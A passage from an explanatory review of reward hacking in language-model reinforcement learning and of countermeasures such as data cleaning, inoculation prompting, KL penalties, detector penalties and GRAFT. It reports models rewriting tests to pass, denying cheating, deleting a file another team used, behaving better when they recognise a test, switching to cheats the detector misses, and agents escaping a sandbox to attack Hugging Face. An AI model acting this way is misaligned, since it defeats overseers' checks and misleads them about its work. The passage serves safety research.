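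Leike and Hutter's theorem proves that such priors exist, but it doesn't show that trained agents have similar priors. It also doesn't imply that caution is safe, because the prior could keep the agent following a harmful policy.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2021) examined the opposite risk in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its performance eventually approaches that of the best policy, whichever environment it is in. They considered agents with this guarantee across all environments that a program could simulate, including those that involve chance. Under one further assumption, they proved that such an agent will, with probability 1, eventually be destroyed or incapacitated. An agent is incapacitated, roughly, when nothing it does matters much any more.

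However much an agent has seen, some possible world fits all its observations and has a great reward that follows from an action it has avoided. To guarantee good performance in that world too, the agent has to keep trying such actions, and if one of them is fatal, it will eventually take it. This argument also assumes that the agent's prospects in the real environment never approach the highest possible reward, since otherwise it would not need to look for anything better. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake.

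"Eventually" can mean a very long time. Suppose each exploratory action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being fatal. An agent that explores on 1 percent of its steps has an even chance of surviving about 69,000 steps. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t also keeps exploring forever, but it has an even chance of surviving about 10^301 steps. With probability 1/t², the agent will probably survive forever, but it makes fewer than two exploratory moves on average and may never find the best action. The theorem rules out a guarantee over unlimited time, but it is of little use for judging how dangerous a particular training run is.

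The two results describe opposite failures. An agent that trusts its prior may never test a false belief, while one that tries everything will eventually take any fatal action available to it. To do better than both, an agent needs some reliable information about which actions are dangerous before it tries them.

In most training, developers can make mistakes reversible by running the agent in a simulation they can reset. But resetting the simulation doesn't undo what an agent does outside it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, recounts how OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark in July escaped their offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer.

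### Estimating the chance of a very rare cheat

If developers knew how often a starting model would cheat, they could multiply that rate by the number of attempts in a planned run to estimate whether training was likely to discover the cheat. Counting is impractical for very rare behaviour, so EleutherAI tried importance sampling, a standard statistical method that makes a rare event common in the samples and then corrects the estimate for the oversampling.

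A reasoning model writes out its thoughts before it answers. The researchers started the model off with a few words of reasoning likely to lead to a cheat, and let it continue. If p is the probability that the model would have written that opening itself, and q is the probability that the sampling method produces it, then

estimated cheating rate = average over samples of (1 if the model cheats, otherwise 0) × p/q.

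Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of starting with "Maybe I can bypass the checker", and cheats half the time when it does. The true rate of cheating by this route is one in 2 million, so estimating it by sampling from the model directly would take millions of samples. Now suppose a second model writes the openings, and it writes this one 20 percent of the time. Out of 100 samples, about 20 begin this way and 10 lead to a cheat. Each cheat counts for 0.000001/0.2 = 0.000005, the ratio of the two models' chances of writing that opening. The average over all 100 samples is then 0.0000005, or one in 2 million.

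The estimate goes wrong if the model usually cheats by another route. Suppose the same model starts with "First, look at the expected output" in 1 percent of its attempts, and 1 percent of those end in a cheat, perhaps by accident. This route produces a cheat once in 10,000 attempts, 200 times as often as the first. But the second model writes this opening only once in 100,000 samples, so a batch of 100 will almost certainly miss it and the estimate will stay at one in 2 million. If the opening did appear and led to a cheat, that sample would have a weight of 0.01/0.00001 = 1,000. Averaged over the batch, this would raise the estimated probability to 10, which is impossible. The method is right on average over endless repetitions, but any single estimate is likely to be far too low.

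EleutherAI's results followed this pattern. The group fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on coding exploits and saved copies along the way. To get natural-sounding openings, it trained another copy to give cheating solutions without any reasoning, then had that copy write its own reasoning. For the first saved copy, the estimated cheating rate was about 3 in a billion. Direct counting gave about 3 in 10,000, though from only two cheats in roughly 10,000 attempts. A run of 5 million attempts would have a 1.5 percent chance of producing even one cheat at the estimated rate, but would produce about 1,450 at the measured rate. Some later estimates exceeded 1, which is impossible for a probability.

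The openings were designed on the assumption that a model plans to cheat before cheating, but many early cheats looked accidental. After about 15 training steps, 62.5 percent of the cheats came from reasoning that contained no words such as "exploit" or "bypass". Cheats that nobody has thought of are even harder to catch, because the model that writes the openings learns from examples of known cheats.

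The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. Measured over the first few saved copies, the trend perfectly separated six cases in which cheating later passed 10 percent from ten in which it didn't. That was an easy test, though, since eight of the ten came from models with no training on exploits. EleutherAI also used fine-tuning throughout, so it is unclear whether the trend would predict cheating during reinforcement learning.

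### How often do the newest models cheat?

News reports in early December 2026 said that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than their rivals. The original source is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests from Gray Swan, a company that specialises in them. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged across 25 scenarios. Faisal describes the test, which repeats each variant five times, and gives further results. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

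| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences between the top and bottom of the table are too large to be due to chance, but the differences among the best models could be. For example, the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Low rates are far from universal among current models, since four with downloadable weights cheated in 16.6 to 44.1 percent of runs.

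Reward hacking rates depend heavily on the tasks. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found rates from 0 to 13.9 percent in 13 earlier models that used tools to complete multi-step tasks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that 37.1 percent of apparent successes on 23 cybersecurity challenges involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. All but one of the 22 models cheated when the prompt didn't forbid it. The UK AI Security Institute also saw cheating in all five leading models it tested on cybersecurity tasks, and most of the models denied it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

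A model may also cheat less because it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher writing as peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same sentence changed the rate only from 57 to 53 percent. The work took only a couple of days and peralice calls it tentative, but it is a good reason not to treat a low benchmark score as the rate at which a model will cheat in training or in ordinary use.

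Even the lowest rate in Gray Swan's table would be high enough for training to reinforce cheating. If GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of attempts at a flawed training task, about 12 percent of groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one cheat. Extra exploration would make little difference to whether the model discovered cheating during such a run. Exploration matters most for cheats too rare to show up in a test of this size.

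## Can developers steer exploration away from unsafe strategies?

Fixing the reward is the most direct way to deal with a loophole, but developers can fix only the loopholes they know about. For the rest, they can try to stop the model from finding a cheat, or they can assume it will find one and limit what it learns from doing so. They can act before reinforcement learning begins, while the model samples its attempts, or when training updates the model. Whichever they choose, enough training may still lead the model to find and learn a cheat that earns more reward.

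### Cleaning the examples

A filter based on test results keeps answers that pass by cheating, as it did with o4-mini's answers in Countdown-Code. Khalifa and colleagues therefore checked the 15,599 examples against the original problems, removed the roughly 190 cheats and repeated the training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Cheating stayed near zero throughout, whereas the model trained on the uncleaned set ended up cheating in 96 percent of attempts. The new model also solved about 78 percent of the problems without cheating, more than with any other countermeasure they tried.

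Developers need to run such a check only once, but it has to determine whether each answer is actually correct, which is easy for arithmetic but hard for most other work. A check that caught 80 percent of the cheats in this set would leave 38, or about one example in 400. Khalifa and colleagues didn't test whether a model could still learn to cheat from so few.

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a much weaker filter. Half of their coding examples involved cheating, and the filter removed a random fifth of those, so 44 percent of the remaining examples still involved cheating. A Qwen3-32B model fine-tuned on these examples cheated on more than about 5 percent of test tasks, while almost every other method in the comparison kept the rate below that.

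Clean examples make a model less likely to try a cheat, but they don't remove the loophole from the reward. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct found the loophole without seeing any examples.

### Training on documents about well-behaved AI

Developers can also change the exploration prior by adding documents during pretraining or during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. Geodesic Research argues for intervening this early because bad habits learned during long reinforcement learning may be hard to remove later. In a discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, a Geodesic researcher reports that adding positive documents about AI worked much better than leaving out negative ones.

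The main doubt is whether the effect lasts. For OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), researchers trained a model on 230,000 articles, stories and other texts in which an AI faces a choice and behaves well. According to Jose and Stastny's summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), the model did better on tests that resembled the documents, but the gains disappeared in more realistic tests or after training in reasoning. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the wider evidence as mixed, since some effects of this kind have persisted through reinforcement learning.

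Adding demonstrations may help. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes training Gemini 3 Flash on documents about its good traits and then on example chats that showed those traits. Training on the chats made the model show these traits reliably, even in situations unlike the training examples.

Geodesic's quarantine token is a way to let a model learn from bad material without adopting the bad behaviour in general. The documents in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describe a training mode that developers switch on by putting a new marker in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). According to the documents, AI systems may misbehave in this mode so that researchers can study them, but behave as intended outside it. Developers can then include the marker when they train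 on material that might teach bad habits, and leave it out when they deploy the model.

The model should not be able to switch the mode on by writing the marker itself. Geodesic Research's *nemotron-base-tokenizer-mq* (2026), a software component for this project, therefore excludes the marker from the training loss, so the model learns the text around the marker without learning to produce it. Young, one of the researchers, reports that the method worked on Nemotron 120B, a 120-billion-parameter model, in that misalignment generalized selectively. But the model still learns the bad behaviour, so safety depends on nothing else triggering it in deployment.

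### Forbidding the cheat

A prompt that prohibits cheating can make a model try cheats less often during training. Khalifa and colleagues added such instructions during reinforcement learning of the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model that had learned from o4-mini's cheats. Both a mild and a strict version kept cheating below 20 percent and worked faster than penalties. But the share of problems the model solved honestly settled near 40 percent with the mild version and fell to zero with the strict one.

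A prohibition also has to hold over a large number of attempts. Suppose it cuts the rate of cheating from 7 percent to 0.1 percent. A run of 160,000 attempts, the size of those in Countdown-Code, would still contain about 160 cheats even if training never made cheating more common. Each successful cheat would earn full reward, and training would reinforce cheating despite the instruction.

### Permitting the cheat

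With inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable, or even ask for it, then remove the instruction before deployment. Because the instruction already prompts the model to cheat, training is less likely to change its general habits.

For example, a model might be trained on answers that are all in Spanish and in capital letters. If the training prompts include the sentence "You always speak in Spanish", the model learns to write in capitals but still answers in English once that sentence is removed.

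There is better evidence that inoculation prompting prevents the wider misbehaviour that can come with cheating than that it prevents cheating itself. Jose and Stastny report that it was the most reliable of the remedies Anthropic tried in its 2025 experiment on both problems. The model still cheated, but it didn't become broadly misaligned. Penalties based on an accurate detector also worked. Later training on human preferences was less dependable, and *Conditional misalignment* (2026) notes that the model still misbehaved in some contexts afterwards.

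Jose and Stastny repeated the main comparison with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned on average across three sets of evaluations, which included chances to blackmail someone and to frame a colleague. With an inoculation prompt, cheating models scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. However, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts in the models they tested.

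Jose and Stastny also tried to deliver the same message before reinforcement learning. If this worked, it would protect a model during later training that the developer doesn't control. They trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after reinforcement learning, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without the documents. It also found the cheats sooner, presumably because the documents described them and made them seem acceptable.

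Documents did work when they created a new association instead of replacing an old one. One model was trained on documents saying that reward hackers prefer to judge actions by their consequences. After it learned to cheat, it gave more answers of that kind to ethical questions. Jose and Stastny suggest that their documents could not undo the link between reward hacking and bad behaviour because pretraining had already made it too strong. They tested only one model, and a larger or more specific set of documents might do better.

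Inoculation prompting has a less consistent record of preventing cheating itself. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a model fine-tuned on examples of cheating did not learn to cheat when the training prompts had asked for it. Khalifa and colleagues also found that the method nearly eliminated cheating in Countdown-Code once they removed the instruction, though honest performance dropped early in training and only partly recovered. In the December 2025 benchmark discussed below, some inoculated models rarely cheated afterwards, while others cheated almost all the time.

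Inoculation prompting also makes the model explore the cheat more. If the model would probably never find the cheat on its own, asking for it creates the problem that the prompt is supposed to limit. The method makes more sense when the model is likely to find the cheat anyway.

Removing the prompt may not remove every trigger for misbehavior. *Conditional misalignment* describes models that seemed well behaved after inoculation prompting but misbehaved when a new prompt contained cues from the bad training data. For instance, a model trained on insecure code might behave badly only when a request resembles that code. Safety tests without those cues would miss the problem.

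### Staying close to the starting model

A strong enough KL penalty can keep a rare cheat rare, as calculated earlier. But the penalty preserves whatever the reference model does, so it offers little protection if that model already cheats in 7 percent of attempts.

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) raise a deeper objection. The reference model is usually a predictor trained on human text, so an agent can stay close to its predictions and still depart from what people actually do. This difference matters most in new situations.

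Their argument starts from an ideal predictor that considers every explanation a computer program could express and gives simpler programs more weight. When something unprecedented happens, the predictor can't determine how people would respond, so it has to give some probability to actions that no trustworthy person would take. Simple actions should be especially hard to rule out. Because "do whatever earns the most reward" is simple to state as a program, a reinforcement learning agent can adopt that policy with a modest KL penalty.

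Cohen and colleagues prove an upper limit on this penalty. The limit depends mainly on the length of the shortest program that describes the reward and the new event, and it doesn't depend on how well the humans in the training data behaved. More data helps only by making simple new events scarcer, which happens extremely slowly.

If the reference model would follow some pattern with probability q, following it every time adds −ln q nats of KL divergence. A pattern with a one-in-22,000 chance adds 10 nats, and a one-in-a-million cheat adds 13.8. Over an answer of 1,000 tokens, 13.8 nats averages only 0.014 per token, which could look negligible to a developer who tracks that average. Cohen and colleagues recommend watching the total.

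An experiment with Mixtral, an open language model, tested part of the argument. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and its reward depended on how positive the student's replies sounded. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of up to 256 tokens. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The agent used much of its budget to start this pattern, but continuing it took very little more. With 10 nats, it did this less consistently. Another language model preferred the original Mixtral's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 89 percent of comparisons, and to the 10-nat agent's in 85 percent.

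The experiment produced an unhelpful teacher, which is far from a dangerous agent, and the proof concerns a predictor that no one can build. Still, the experiment supports the central step of the argument, because the agent used a small KL budget to settle into a simple pattern that a human teacher would almost never follow.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference model, which would give each action the lowest probability it has under any of several plausible models of human behaviour. If three models gave an action probabilities of 5, 2 and 0 percent, the reference would give it 0, and no finite KL budget would allow it. If the models' predictions differed too much, the agent would ask a person for help. Nobody yet has a practical way to build this for a large language model.

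### Making a detected cheat pay less

Penalties address the incentive directly. A detector flags attempts that look like cheating, and the developer subtracts something from their reward. Khalifa and colleagues used

reward for a cheat = 1 − p,

with p set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Honest solutions still earned 1 and failures 0. All three penalties brought cheating below 20 percent, and larger ones worked faster. Unlike the prohibitions, they let honest performance recover and keep improving. Larger penalties also reduced cheating on ordinary programming problems, from 38 to 15 percent of passing solutions on HumanEval.

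Even with a penalty of p = 0.75, a cheat earns 0.25 and a failure earns nothing, so GRPO still reinforces the cheat when every other attempt in the group fails. A partial penalty works only if the model can solve enough problems honestly to raise the average reward above the cheat's.

These penalties relied on a perfect detector, since every cheat in Countdown-Code requires a file edit that a program can check for. A December 2025 benchmark tested less reliable detectors. It used Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO on programming problems where the model could replace the function that tested its code. Before training, the model cheated or tried to in 0.09 percent of attempts, or about once every four steps at 256 attempts per step. Cheating took over within 80 to 100 steps, and the trained model cheated 79 percent of the time.

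The researchers compared penalties with screening, which leaves flagged attempts out of the update. With a perfect detector, penalties kept cheating at about 0 percent and screening at 0.9 percent, and both models solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. With imperfect detectors, penalties prevented cheating more reliably. A language-model judge was right only about half the time during training, yet penalties based on it still protected against cheating, while models learned to cheat in two of three screening runs. Across all the detectors, cheating rose above 20 percent in four screening runs and one penalty run. However, mistaken penalties punished good code, and with inaccurate detectors they hurt programming performance slightly more than mistaken screening did.

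The one failed penalty run is instructive because its detector was 90 percent accurate. A wrong answer in the right format earned 0.5, and so did a cheat that the detector caught. A cheat that it missed earned 3.5. The average reward for cheating was

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8,

so cheating still paid better than failing. A slightly larger penalty, which left 0.1 for each detected cheat, would have brought the average down to 0.44 and removed that advantage.

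Even a large penalty won't discourage a kind of cheating that the detector always misses. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on Countdown-Code, penalizing it when a detector flagged cheating, but the detector flagged only tests rewritten to pass automatically. The model stopped rewriting tests that way and instead removed the rule that each number may appear only once, which it did in about 26 percent of attempts. A developer relying on the same detector to check the finished model would have found no cheating.

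### Using the model's internal activity

A detector that reads the model's internal activity might recognize a cheat whatever form the code takes. Wu and Tang (2026) tested this idea in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds* by adapting the benchmark's programming task for two other small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B.

They first observed training without any protection. For about 10 steps, the models often rewrote the tests but included real checks, which their own faulty code then failed. The models went back to honest attempts, with little success. From about step 25, they rewrote the tests again, this time just to print a message that everything had passed. A developer who stopped checking at step 20 would have wrongly concluded that the cheating had ended for good.

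Wu and Tang's remedy, Advantage Modification, uses pairs of sentences that differ in whether someone takes an illegitimate shortcut. None of the sentences concerns programming. The average difference in the model's internal activity between the two versions gives a "shortcut" direction. During training, each attempt gets a score z for how far it lies along this direction compared with the rest of its group. If z is above zero, the reward r becomes

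r × (1 − α × σ(z)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

GRPO then computes the advantages from these adjusted rewards. For an attempt with z = 1 and an original reward of 3.5, the adjusted reward is 0.94 with α = 1 and −1.62 with α = 2.

This version of the method, with α = 2, produced the following results:

| Model | Cheating without protection | Cheating with protection | Problems solved without protection | Problems solved with protection |
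|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 24.9% | 1.2% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 5.1% |

The models solved 15.2 and 6.8 percent of the problems when Wu and Tang trained them with neither the loophole nor any protection, so the method recovered much of the lost performance. But α = 1 was largely ineffective, and Phi-4-mini still cheated 84 percent of the time. The formula suggests that α = 1 was too weak because it always leaves some reward for cheating. With α = 2, every positive reward becomes negative when the shortcut score is above average, because σ(z) is more than a half whenever z is positive. Setting α = 2 would also take away the reward from an honest solution that happened to score above average.

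Wu and Tang didn't compare their method with an ordinary penalty, and a cheating rate of 15 to 25 percent is still high. They also studied only one kind of cheat, so it is unclear whether the shortcut direction would catch cheats that a simple detector misses.

### Confining the cheat to removable parameters

Ward and colleagues' method, GRAFT, lets the model earn reward for cheating but controls which part of the network learns to cheat. GRAFT builds on gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced to confine particular capabilities to chosen parts of a network.

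GRAFT freezes the original model and adds two small sets of new parameters, called the retain adapter and the forget adapter. Training then works as follows:

1. The model attempts the tasks with both adapters switched on.
2. A detector flags some of the attempts as cheats.
3. Flagged attempts update only the forget adapter, at double strength. All other attempts update both adapters.
4. In between, the model practises with only the retain adapter, usually on separate tasks that offer no way to cheat.
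5. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

With GRAFT, the detector never changes the reward of an attempt, so the model gains nothing by evading it. In one of Ward and colleagues' small experiments, a model answered simple questions and received extra reward for adding "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed", and the detector missed only "indeed". The model consistently wrote "indeed" when trained with penalties for detected words, but didn't learn to prefer it when trained with GRAFT.

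The Countdown-Code experiment used the same limited detector as the penalty experiment. With both adapters on, the Qwen3-8B model cheated by rewriting the test in up to 38 percent of attempts. Deleting the forget adapter reduced cheating of every kind to nearly zero. On a version of the task where cheating was impossible, the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before reinforcement learning. The routing was essential, because when both adapters learned from every attempt, deleting one still left cheating at about 22 percent.

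Exploration helps explain why the undetected cheats never took hold. If one attempt in a group of 16 uses an undetected cheat and the others fail, its advantage is +3.87. If eight of the others instead use a cheat that the detector catches, that advantage falls to about +1.76 under GRAFT's version of the formula. The model already has a way to earn the reward, so training reinforces the undetected cheat less. Ward and colleagues call this preempting exploration. It can't be the whole explanation, because GRAFT also worked in some small experiments where undetected cheats kept appearing throughout training.

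If the model comes to cheat in every attempt, GRAFT has no honest work to train it on. Useful skills can end up in the forget adapter and be lost when it is removed, and GRAFT often did worse on the intended task than penalties did. In two of the six small test environments, performance fell to nearly zero without the separate practice for the retain adapter. The reinforcement learning experiments used simple rule-based detectors and models with at most 8 billion parameters. Ward and colleagues also chose tasks in which penalties were known to fail.

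GRAFT also needs some examples of cheating that a detector can recognize. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes an attempt to work without labelled examples from training by preparing one adapter in advance to absorb cheating. This approach suppressed about 63 percent of the cheating, less than methods that use labels.

### Does enough training defeat these measures?

The objection is strongest against measures that only make a cheat harder to find. By the growth equation, a cheat that starts 100 times rarer takes about 100 times as long to catch up with honest work. That delay may protect a particular run, but a longer run, a larger reward gap or a related habit learned on another task could remove the protection.

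Other measures change the incentive or what remains after training, so longer training threatens them in different ways:

| Measure | What it changes | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Clean examples, documents about good behaviour, prohibitions | How often the model tries the cheat | The model eventually samples a cheat that still pays more |
| KL penalty | How far the policy can move | The extra reward outweighs the penalty |
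| Penalties, Advantage Modification | How much a detected cheat pays | The model moves to cheats that go undetected |
| Inoculation prompting, quarantine token, GRAFT | What remains once the developer removes the prompt, marker or adapter | The habit spreads beyond the part that the developer removes |

Developers can also reduce the incentive to cheat by making reward easier to earn honestly. When Wu and Tang gave their models easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, but the weaker Llama model returned to cheating. When they limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, both models returned to cheating sooner. These results fit the earlier calculation, in which a cheat's whole advantage came from tasks the model couldn't solve. But models learn less from easy problems, and developers use reinforcement learning largely to improve performance on hard ones.

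Most of these measures can work together. A developer could clean the examples, penalize cheats that a reliable detector finds, and use a less reliable detector only to route updates, as Ward and colleagues suggest. Keeping another detector out of training would give a fairer test of the result. A model that can influence its own exploration could weaken any of these measures.

The experiments are too short to settle how well the measures work in longer training. Each run in the December 2025 benchmark made 51,200 attempts, about a hundredth of the number in R1-Zero's training. A cheat with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt would have had only a 5 percent chance of appearing in such a run, so the benchmark provides little evidence on whether penalties or screening would still work once training had found cheats that rare.
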